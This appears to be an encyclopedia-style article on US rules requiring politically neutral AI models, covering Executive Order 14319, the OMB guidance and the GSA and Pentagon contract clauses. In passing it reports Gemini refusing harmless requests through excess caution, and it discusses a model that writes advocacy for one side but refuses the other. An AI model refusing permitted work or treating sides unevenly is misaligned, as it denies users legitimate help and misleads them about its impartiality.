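# Government requirements that AI models be politically neutral

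## How language models acquire political leanings and why governments took an interest

Political neutrality requirements are government rules on how AI models must treat politically contested subjects. Some require a model to be "unbiased" or "truth-seeking", while others require it to follow the state's official values. The best-documented case is in the United States, where President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a mostly hostile American word for progressive views on race and gender. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

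A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. To write a reply, the model assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next in the text, selects one, adds it and repeats. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. A political leaning appears only as a tendency across many answers. Nobody types political opinions into the weights, and they contain no list of positions that an inspector could read.

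### Where a leaning can enter

Language models are first trained on text such as web pages, books, news, forums and computer code. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to make what the writer actually wrote more likely. Almost all writers complete "The capital of France is" the same way, but they complete "Rent control leads to" differently, so the model's probabilities depend on who wrote about rent control, how often and where. People who publish a lot are not a representative sample of voters. Developers also remove spam and abuse and sometimes give extra weight to sources they trust. Any of these choices can shift the political mix of the text, whether or not anyone intended it.

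A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training. They first train it on sample dialogues with good answers. Raters, who may be people or another AI model working from written principles, then compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. The developer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Political leanings can enter through the raters' instructions, and through their own judgement where the instructions don't cover a case. A company makes a deliberate political choice when it tells raters to reward answers that give both sides of the abortion debate, but a rater can also introduce a leaning that nobody intended by finding one side's phrasing more reasonable. Rules on other subjects can have political effects too. If raters mark down anything that might offend, the model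 may refuse a joke about one politician but supply the same joke about a rival.

The system prompt is a standing set of plain-language instructions that the developer or operator (the company or agency that builds a product on the model) places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. It does not change the model's weights, but a one-line instruction to give no opinions on elections can change the answers at once and at almost no cost. Buyers who go through a reseller may get several layers of these instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), under current federal guidance a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose the controls it added, including system prompts, content filters and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

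A developer may write the rating instructions or system prompt so that its model favours a political position. Other leanings come from the training text or the raters' habits without anyone choosing them, and from outside the two kinds look alike. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), relayed a Washington Post analysis in which two leading models gave far more left-leaning than right-leaning answers, but a count of answers cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended this. The distinction matters legally because Trump's order forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally". A narrow reading of that word could allow a slant inherited from training text but prohibit a developer's deliberate attempt to correct it.

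### Google's historical images

The political leanings of AI models became a political issue after Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, pictures were circulating that showed historical figures as the wrong race. Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that the tool often played down or ignored white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, named Elon Musk among the critics calling the company "woke". Google suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people on 22 February.

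A day later Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range is plainly wrong, he explained. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning had changed the model's weights or worked through added instructions.

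The preamble to Trump's order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), evidently describes the same episode. It refers to an unnamed "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and blames training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. DEI is the usual American name for programmes meant to promote the representation and fair treatment of disadvantaged groups. Nobody disputes the pictures or that Google was aiming for variety, but Raghavan's explanation of the cause differs from the order's. Raghavan attributed the pictures to a missing exception, which better tuning could supply, while the order holds that DEI itself displaces the commitment to truth. Raghavan had an obvious interest in the milder explanation, though Google's quick withdrawal of the feature suggests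 that the company had not intended these results.

The pictures were also an odd basis for a rule about language models. The faulty feature ran on Imagen 2, an image model, while the order's two principles apply to purchases of models that generate "natural-language responses".

### Equity rules and their repeal

No federal rule had required Google to vary its pictures, but the government was then writing values into its own use of AI. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). One of its eight principles was that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights". Biden also wrote that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it, and the data it is built on, which comes close to conceding that no model is free of values.

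On 28 March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which turns presidential policy into instructions for agencies, put the principle into practice in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The document's equity duties applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions on matters such as housing, credit or public benefits. An agency that screened benefit claims with a model had to check whether the model's accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups and whether any seemingly harmless data acted as a proxy for race or age. It then had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, "or that decrease equity". If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions.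 Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply.

A second memo, on purchasing, came closer to regulating what a chatbot may write. OMB (2024) told agencies buying general-purpose generative AI for wide internal use to require vendors to use best practices to prevent "toxic, false, illegal, violent, or otherwise harmful content". OMB also wanted vendors to identify potential biases in their systems and propose remedies. Those terms did not define "toxic", so vendors would have had to decide much of what counted.

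Most of this lasted about a year or less. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*, already called for AI "free from ideological bias". On 3 April OMB replaced both memos. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the old and new versions of the first memo line by line. The new version omitted the words "equity" and "bias", the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, and the option to ask for a human instead.

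Much stayed the same, though, including the definition of AI, the testing before use, and the rule that an agency must stop using a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices. Agencies still had to look for effects that might break civil rights law, partly because Congress had written civil rights into the statute behind the memos. Friedler and Selbst read the cuts as a deliberate narrowing from harmful bias in general to discrimination that is already illegal, though they grant that some cuts may only have been tidying. Their judgement of motive calls for some care because Friedler helped write the Biden memo, but the deletions themselves are easy to check.

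The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, recommended that the government contract only with developers of leading LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also proposed removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. The same passage urged that government policy not interfere with free expression in AI. Trump signed the order on the day the plan came out, and FedScoop reported that a senior official told reporters DEI was the "main" target.

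Both the Biden and Trump administrations used rules on federal AI to promote values, but in different ways. Biden's equity duties depended on how an agency used a model, so they applied when it helped decide benefit claims but not when it summarised meetings. Trump's principles apply when an agency buys an LLM, whatever the agency does with it. Evidence of a fault under Biden's rules was mostly statistical, a gap in accuracy or outcomes between groups of people, while under Trump's it lies in the wording of answers and what the developer meant by them. The Biden administration also openly named equity as the value it was promoting and invited argument about it. The Trump administration presents its rules as removing values, yet singles out one side's ideas as the example of dogma. However, many people who reject the order's preamble would accept truthfulness and nonpartisanship as aims for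 a government chatbot, and Biden's "decrease equity" standard went beyond anything Congress had enacted.

### Four levers on a model's values

Trump's order works through federal purchasing. The government, like a private firm, can refuse to buy a product it does not like. Formally, the order affects only companies that want federal contracts, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But a vendor may find it cheaper to maintain one version for everyone, in which case terms written for agencies would also shape what the public gets.

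Licensing is much stronger, because a company needs official clearance before it can offer a model to the public. A developer that refuses the conditions loses the whole market rather than one customer. China licenses models this way, and one of its conditions is conformity to official values.

Liability and consumer law apply after a model is released. A state can treat certain outputs as unlawful in themselves, or treat a company's promise of an impartial product as deceptive. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that during the Gemini affair, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, raised a possible breach of the country's IT laws. Such a warning can prompt a company to act long before any court rules.

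Governments can also apply informal pressure through public denunciation, private calls and hints about future business. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, faced a harsh form of this pressure after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and for a time ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, according to 商傳媒. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat. The dispute was about what the military could do with the model, and Trump added the political label. It also shows how quickly informal pressure can lead to formal action, which a company can at least challenge in court. In October 2026 Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing before the full federal appeals court in Washington.

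### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with equity among its principles.
- **22 February 2024:** Google suspends Gemini's images of people.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB sets equity duties for agencies that use rights-impacting AI.
- **24 September 2024:** OMB issues the companion memo on buying AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order.
- **3 April 2025:** OMB replaces both Biden-era memos.
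- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, and Trump signs Executive Order 14319.
- **11 December 2025:** OMB tells agencies how to apply the order, in Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies have until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Digital Policy Alert, in *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, gives 11 December 2027 as the memo's expiry date under its sunset provision.
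- **By 1 August 2026:** The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted contract terms to carry the principles. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, calls the draft difficult to implement.
- **20 October 2026:** The Pentagon sends its buyers template contract language. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparently non-compliant output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

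## What the 2025 executive order says and whom it binds

Executive Order 14319 fills less than three pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Section 1 states Trump's complaint about biased AI, section 2 defines four terms, section 3 contains the two Unbiased AI Principles, section 4 covers their implementation, and section 5 is mostly standard legal disclaimers.

Nearly all the political language is in section 1, where Trump calls DEI "pervasive and destructive" and an "existential threat to reliable AI". The rest reads like an ordinary purchasing rule and mentions DEI only once. The word "woke" appears only in the order's title. Lawfare's *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, a legal analysis from August 2025, attributes this "split personality" to the administration's wish for both a message to its political base and a legally defensible rule.

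### Whom the order binds

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Trump addressed this one to agency heads, who must "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" the two principles. The term "agency" covers civilian and military departments, independent establishments such as NASA, and corporations that the government wholly owns, but not Congress, the courts or state governments. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. One sentence begins "Developers shall not", but developers take on that duty only when a federal agency buys their models, through their own contract or a reseller's.

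The order tells agencies to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" its principles. Read literally, this phrase concerns how the developer built the model, so a company that worked seriously towards truthful answers would qualify even if its model sometimes got a date wrong. A stricter reading would leave agencies with nothing to buy, because every LLM makes factual mistakes. But the principles also describe how models must behave, and section 4 requires contract terms under which "the procured LLM" itself must comply. A vendor that followed good development practices could therefore meet the purchasing condition and still breach its contract if the model gave bad answers.

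### The wording of the two principles

Under the truth-seeking principle, an LLM must be truthful when a user's prompt seeks "factual information or analysis". It must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete ...". These requirements apply to outputs, so the developer's intent makes no difference if a model gives a false account of a vaccine trial. Because the principle covers only factual requests, it seems to exclude poems, jokes and role play. Lawfare calls the duty to admit uncertainty the most valuable part, because it discourages models from confidently inventing answers. It considers the word "objective" unhelpful and argues that a rule about verifiable answers and open sources would have been better, because an agency could apply it more easily.

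The ideological neutrality principle contains two rules. The first requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such ...". The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless the user requested those judgments or can easily discover them.

Read literally, the neutral-tool rule also concerns outputs. But the verb "manipulate" usually implies a purpose, and its subject in the rule is the LLM, not the developer. An agency could read the rule as covering any consistent slant in the answers, or only a slant that someone introduced deliberately.

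Section 2 defines neither "ideological dogmas" nor DEI. The closest the order comes to a definition is a list in the preamble, where DEI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in outputs, incorporating concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias, and discriminating by race or sex. According to *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks credited the conservative strategist Chris Rufo with helping to define "woke" for the order. The phrase "such as DEI" makes DEI only one example, so a libertarian or religious dogma could also count, but the order gives no test for recognising one. When OMB restated the principle in December 2025, it left out "such as DEI" and added no definition.

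A recent case suggests why a definition matters. Another of Trump's orders, number 14398 of March 2026, bars federal contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities". On 14 October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson declined to block it while a lawsuit continues. National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'* reported that Abelson found the phrase "far from self-explanatory" and thought that, without a definition, it might well have violated the First Amendment. The order avoided that problem by defining the phrase as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity", which has a settled legal meaning. Executive Order 14319 has no similar definition. The comparison is limited, though, because Abelson was ruling on how contractors behave, while the Unbiased AI Principles describe a product that the government is buying.

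The encoding rule depends on the developer's intent. Because it refers to judgements in a model's "outputs", it covers system prompts as well as training. Lawfare reads "intentionally" narrowly, as covering deliberate choices in post-training but not values inherited from training text. Even so, people can disagree about the intent behind the same behaviour. Google blamed faulty tuning for Gemini's historical pictures, but the venture capitalist and Trump adviser Marc Andreessen called them "100% intentional", as The Star reported.

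It is also unclear what a developer must intend. Companies routinely train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and misinformation, and *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that such policies carry many of the moral assumptions of liberalism. A developer adopts these policies intentionally, but may sincerely regard them as safety measures and not as ideology. If the paper is right and intending the policy is enough, most commercial models are in breach. If the developer must also think of the policy as partisan, a zealot who believes he is merely stating the truth would not be in breach.

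### Disclosure as a way to comply

The encoding rule exempts judgements "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A developer may therefore build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can easily find out about it.

Section 4 builds on the exception by requiring OMB to issue guidance that lets vendors meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing a system prompt, specifications (written accounts of how a model should behave), evaluations or other relevant documents. The guidance also had to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data.

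Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and only makes developers disclose deliberate steering. He also told the Associated Press that the order does not dictate which outputs companies may produce. Chilson describes the encoding rule fairly but leaves out the duty to be truthful and the neutral-tool rule, neither of which has an exception for disclosure. In the same Star report, Jim Secreto, a former Biden official, predicted that companies would find compliance extremely difficult because models reflect the contradictions and biases in their training data. He also expected the contracts at stake to push companies to censor themselves. His concern about training data makes most sense if agencies apply the neutral-tool rule to outputs regardless of the developer's intent.

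Disclosing system prompts takes little effort, and Anthropic and xAI already post some online, as Lawfare pointed out. However, *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reports that most developers of general-purpose models keep theirs confidential and that many models have instructions not to reveal them. The paper reviews 287 papers on system prompts and finds contradictory claims about how reliably they control a model. Their effects can change with the phrasing, the order of the instructions and the length of the conversation. A system prompt is therefore good evidence of what a developer wanted but weak evidence of what the model does. The paper warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a carefully drafted prompt meets the paperwork requirements but nobody checks the model's answers. Developers can also rewrite a prompt at short notice.

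This weakness may not matter much for the encoding rule, since an inspector looking for hidden steering needs to see the developer's instructions. It matters a great deal if an agency accepts the same document as proof that the answers are neutral. Another problem is that the exception depends on what the end user can readily find, but section 4 does not specify who must receive the documents. A vendor might give its system prompt to a contracting officer and never show it to the veteran using the agency's chatbot.

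### Latitude, exceptions and costs

OMB had 120 days to issue its guidance, until 20 November 2025, and missed the deadline by three weeks. The guidance had to "account for technical limitations". This concession is important because AI models choose their words by probability, so no developer can guarantee every answer. The guidance also had to "avoid over-prescription" and leave vendors free to take different approaches. Both instructions make it harder for an agency to insist on one style of neutral answer and easier for a vendor to argue that a lapse was unavoidable.

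Trump also told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. By statute, these are roughly systems used for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, but not routine ones such as payroll. OMB exempted these systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The exemption does not cover the Pentagon as a whole. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that John Tenaglia, who directs the department's acquisition policy, told its buyers in October 2026 that compliance was mandatory, though they could tailor the contract language to the risk of each purchase.

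The order penalizes vendors through their contracts. Every new LLM contract after OMB's guidance must require compliance, and agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor in breach gets "a reasonable period" to fix the problem. If the agency ends the contract because the vendor fails to do so, the vendor pays the "decommissioning costs". The order does not define or cap these costs, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) refers only to "certain costs". Presumably they include removing the model from the agency's systems, and perhaps moving staff to a replacement. The sum might be trivial for a chatbot in one office but very large for a model built into an agency's benefits system.

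### What the order leaves out

The order contains no test, score or threshold. It does not specify how many slanted answers make a model partisan, which questions an agency should ask or whose judgement of slant counts. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, expected contracting officers to make the decision, and thought they would need a great deal of discretion and would probably get little practical guidance. Two officers could read the order correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

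Under Section 5, the order creates no new right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot favours Republicans cannot sue under the order, and neither can a company that lost a sale to a more biased rival. A vendor could still dispute a termination under its contract or bring a constitutional claim, because those rights do not come from the order.

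### Four models under the text

Suppose an agency is choosing a chatbot, and a user asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs.

The easiest case is a model with a hidden system prompt that tells it to favour the Republican position on economic questions. The developer has breached the encoding rule by deliberately encoding a partisan judgement that the user neither asked for nor can find. The model is also not a "nonpartisan" tool, and if it leaves out good studies that point the other way, it probably fails the truth-seeking principle too. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) cites a similar real example, a leaked xAI system prompt with the instruction to "avoid any answers that are woke". If agencies apply the order even-handedly, it covers an instruction like that as much as a progressive one. Because the rule refers to "developers", however, it is unclear whether it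 covers a prompt written by a reseller or by the agency itself.

Now suppose the developer publishes the same prompt. The answers stay the same, but a link beside the chat window makes the judgement "readily accessible to the end user", which satisfies the encoding rule. It is less clear that a document buried on the developer's website would. The neutral-tool rule is still a problem because the model is as partisan as before. On Chilson's reading, disclosure is enough to satisfy that rule, but on a literal reading the agency must still refuse the model. Section 4 gives Chilson some support by describing a requirement "to be transparent", but it does not make transparency the neutrality principle's only requirement. Publishing the prompt also does not excuse an untruthful answer.

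A model may also lean left on the minimum wage only because its training text did. Its developer did not intend the slant and so has not breached the encoding rule. Whether the model counts as a neutral tool depends on how an agency reads "manipulate". A false account of the evidence would breach the truth-seeking principle, but a warmer tone towards one side probably would not. The order leaves unclear whether a developer breaches the encoding rule if it measures the slant and sells the model anyway. An agency might treat the decision to leave the slant in place as intentional, although knowing about a slant is not quite the same as intending it. The developer's own evaluations, which section 4 accepts as a form of disclosure, would then be evidence against it.

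Finally, a model might write a fiery essay in favour of a higher minimum wage because the user asked for one. The exception for judgements "prompted by" the user covers this, and a tool that will argue either side on request is nonpartisan in the ordinary sense. The user wanted advocacy, not "factual information or analysis", so the truth-seeking principle probably does not apply to the argument, though it might apply to an invented statistic inside it. A model that writes this essay but refuses to write the opposite one is a harder case. Trump makes a similar complaint in the preamble, about an AI model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. The user does not prompt the refusal, so the exception would not protect the developer, but an agency relying on the encoding rule would still have to show that the developer intended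 the difference.

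## How the order became contract terms

A company that sells a chatbot to the government has no obligations under Executive Order 14319 until an agency writes them into the contract. In December 2025, OMB told agencies what such terms had to cover but left the wording to them. Three large buyers, the General Services Administration (GSA), the Energy Department and the Pentagon, have since written their own terms. All three started from the same two principles, but they require quite different promises from vendors.

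### The documents OMB wants from vendors

OMB's memo covers any LLM that an agency buys, however the agency deploys or modifies it. It excludes national security systems, AI that a contractor chooses to use for its own administration, and models under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check those open-source models against the principles before using them. Agencies must draw on the guidance for image and voice generators where practicable, which partly covers products like Gemini's image tool.

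OMB turned the principles largely into a demand for documents. In every solicitation for an LLM (an invitation to companies to make offers), the agency must request four things:

- **An acceptable use policy**, the developer's account of what customers may and may not do with the model.
- **A model, system or data card**, which summarises the training process, known risks and test scores.
- **Resources for users**, such as tutorials or developer guides.
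- **A feedback channel** through which users can report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers commonly publish the first three already, and OMB accepts a general inbox as the fourth, so a vendor can meet the minimum without ever testing its model for political slant.

An agency that wants more assurance can also request system prompts, a description of the content filters, the vendor's own bias evaluations and their methods, and the results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. OMB suggests that an agency may need to request more when the public will use the chatbot. It is particularly interested in how system prompts instruct a model to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". As an example of an evaluation method, OMB gives the paired-prompt test, which makes the same request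 from two opposing political sides and compares the answers. How much an agency needs depends on how it will use the model. OMB notes that for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality.

Vendors may also have to disclose any training done abroad and any change they made to comply with rules from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". The obvious target is foreign regulation, such as the European Union's, but the phrase, read literally, also covers American states. A developer that adjusted its model to satisfy a California law might have to report that too.

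*In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it prohibits no particular model and only requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. That describes the paperwork fairly but understates the agency's job. OMB expects the agency to use the documents to determine whether the model complies, and the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract, has to make that decision without a standard for compliance.

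Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. The Government Contractor (2026), a legal journal, explained that agencies adding compliance terms to an existing contract should do so before using any option to extend it. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but its lapse would not end Trump's order or the clauses in signed contracts.

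### Why materiality matters

OMB also told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". In ordinary contract law, a serious breach lets the other side end the contract, while a trivial one usually does not, and the parties often argue about which kind it was. The label settles much of that argument in advance, because a vendor that has signed such a term can hardly claim that a missing bias evaluation was minor. OMB said it wanted the label to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a breach.

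The memo applies the label "material" to its two lists of disclosures. Read literally, this makes handing over the documents material, but not the neutrality of the answers. An agency that wants to end a contract over slanted answers would do better to say in the contract that compliance with the principles is also material, as the Energy Department later did.

Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, because the falsehood has to be material to the payment. The Act lets the government recover triple damages, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf. The Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that GSA's June draft would expose contractors to this kind of liability. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Defense Contracting*, a legal article about military AI contracts in general,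 identifies overstated accuracy and undisclosed limitations as common grounds for such claims.

Lawyers see a risk, but it probably lies more in the vendor's documents than in the chatbot's answers, because a slanted answer is not a claim for payment. A vendor would be in much more danger if it billed the agency after deleting a partisan line from the copy of the system prompt it provided, or after reporting bias scores it knew were wrong. Even then, the government could not win just by having labeled neutrality a condition of payment, since the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but not conclusive.

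### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA negotiates long-running agreements with suppliers, and other agencies then place orders under them, so its wording matters well beyond GSA itself.

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. The draft dealt mostly with who owns the government's data and who may see it, and the Unbiased AI Principles came near the end. Industry criticized it heavily, partly because it banned all foreign AI components. GSA published a revised version, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. It issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October.

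The final clause is a class deviation, an approved departure from acquisition regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's buyers may use the new wording at once and must use it in solicitations from the effective date. They can also choose to add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains in force until GSA rescinds it or incorporates it into the regulations. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come, so the wording could change again.

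GSA sends new terms in bulk to companies that already have a contract on its main list of suppliers, the Multiple Award Schedule. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, GSA planned to include the clause in an update on 6 November. Suppliers can formally refuse such changes, but National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written about an earlier version of the clause, warned that they would have 60 days to accept and that GSA can decline to renew the contracts of those that do not.

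| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it covers** | Contractors that provide AI under a GSA contract or use it to perform one | Contractors whose LLMs process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Contractors selling a system in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it |
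| **Neutrality wording** | Both principles, with DEI as an example of dogma; no exception for prompted or accessible judgements | Both principles, without the DEI example; a list of forbidden methods | No express neutrality duty; accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and admission of uncertainty |
| **Standard of effort** | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | "Ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" |
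| **Government testing** | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks and no duty to disclose them | The same, but with disclosure if the government cites bias as grounds for action against the contractor | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses |
| **Suspension of use** | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | "At any time" |
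| **Decommissioning costs** | Reasonable costs, without a cap | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage of contract value that the contracting officer sets | Up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA's March draft copied most of the order's language but omitted the exception for partisan judgements that the user prompted or can easily find out about. A chatbot could probably still have written a campaign speech on request, because the partisanship in the speech comes from the user. The omission mattered more for disclosure, because a vendor that published a partisan system prompt could have satisfied the order's rule on encoding such judgements and still breached the GSA clause.

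The same draft barred AI systems from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A developer's rules on hateful or offensive content might well count as discretionary, so the provision would have given GSA some control over what models must write, as well as over their political slant. GSA deleted the provision in June.

On neutrality, however, the June draft was stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA had removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. A contractor could no longer excuse a slanted model by pointing to its supplier's normal commercial practice. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quoted the new list of ways a contractor must not embed ideology.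 The list included the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts, and the reference documents that some systems look up before they answer. Lawfare had read the order as covering only deliberate choices in post-training, so GSA went beyond that reading by including training data.

GSA then abandoned nearly all of this. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. It still requires reasonable efforts to ensure that the model answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. The order's phrase "historical accuracy", apparently a reference to the Gemini affair, has become "accuracy". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a law firm's comparison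 of the two later versions, describes the standard as "substantially relaxed".

The final clause also covers fewer contractors than the June draft. A consultancy that uses an LLM internally to help write a report for an agency might have fallen under the draft but is generally outside the final version. However, the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools when the LLM is a material feature, whereas the draft exempted AI built into common products such as word processors.

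### Benchmarks that vendors cannot see

The March draft let GSA test a model at any time, in the form that government staff were using, and required the contractor to supply tools for running the tests automatically. GSA could choose whether to share the results. The draft classed the test questions, data and methods as government data that GSA had no duty to reveal, so a contractor could fail a neutrality test without learning what was in it.

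Keeping test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knows them can train its model to give balanced answers to those questions and leave everything else unchanged. Schools keep exam papers secret for the same reason, but they publish the syllabus, and GSA proposed nothing equivalent. The Business Software Alliance argued that companies cannot build a product to a specification they have never seen, and that different agencies would inevitably write inconsistent tests. It wanted published benchmarks, advance notice and a limit on how often the government could test. GSA could have met much of this objection by publishing the topics and the scoring method while keeping the questions secret.

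The secrecy mattered more because neither the order nor the drafts defined neutrality, so the test would in effect set the standard. If a contract had required, for example, that a model be equally willing to write for either party, a secret test would only have checked a known rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this argument with its coalition partners, warning that the government would have wide discretion to decide whether a model complied and that developers might alter their models to suit a particular administration's political aims.

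In June GSA agreed to disclose its methods when it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor. That would have helped a company contest a decision but not prepare for a test. The final clause still allows automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that also appeared in March. "Unsolicited" suggests that an essay written at a user's request would not count against the model, but the meaning of "ideological" is still unclear. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what the phrase meant. She worried that it could be code for the government labelling some content ideological and then refusing to work with the company (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

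Under the final clause, a contractor no longer explicitly promises neutrality, but the government can still test for it and can suspend the model whenever it likes. This change makes a breach of contract harder to prove and gives the government more power to stop using a model.

### What critics asked for and what GSA changed

In June, GSA had asked commenters five questions about scope, data ownership, roles in the supply chain, subcontracts and foreign control. None was about the Unbiased AI Principles, but many of the more than 75 responses raised them or the closely related question of who should be responsible for a model's behaviour.

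Many government suppliers build applications around another company's LLM, and GSA's drafts made these suppliers responsible for what the LLM did. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data software company Palantir called the assumption behind this "fundamentally flawed and irrational". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed its authority to make it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected more mildly. It told GSA that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", because they can be responsible only for what they control.

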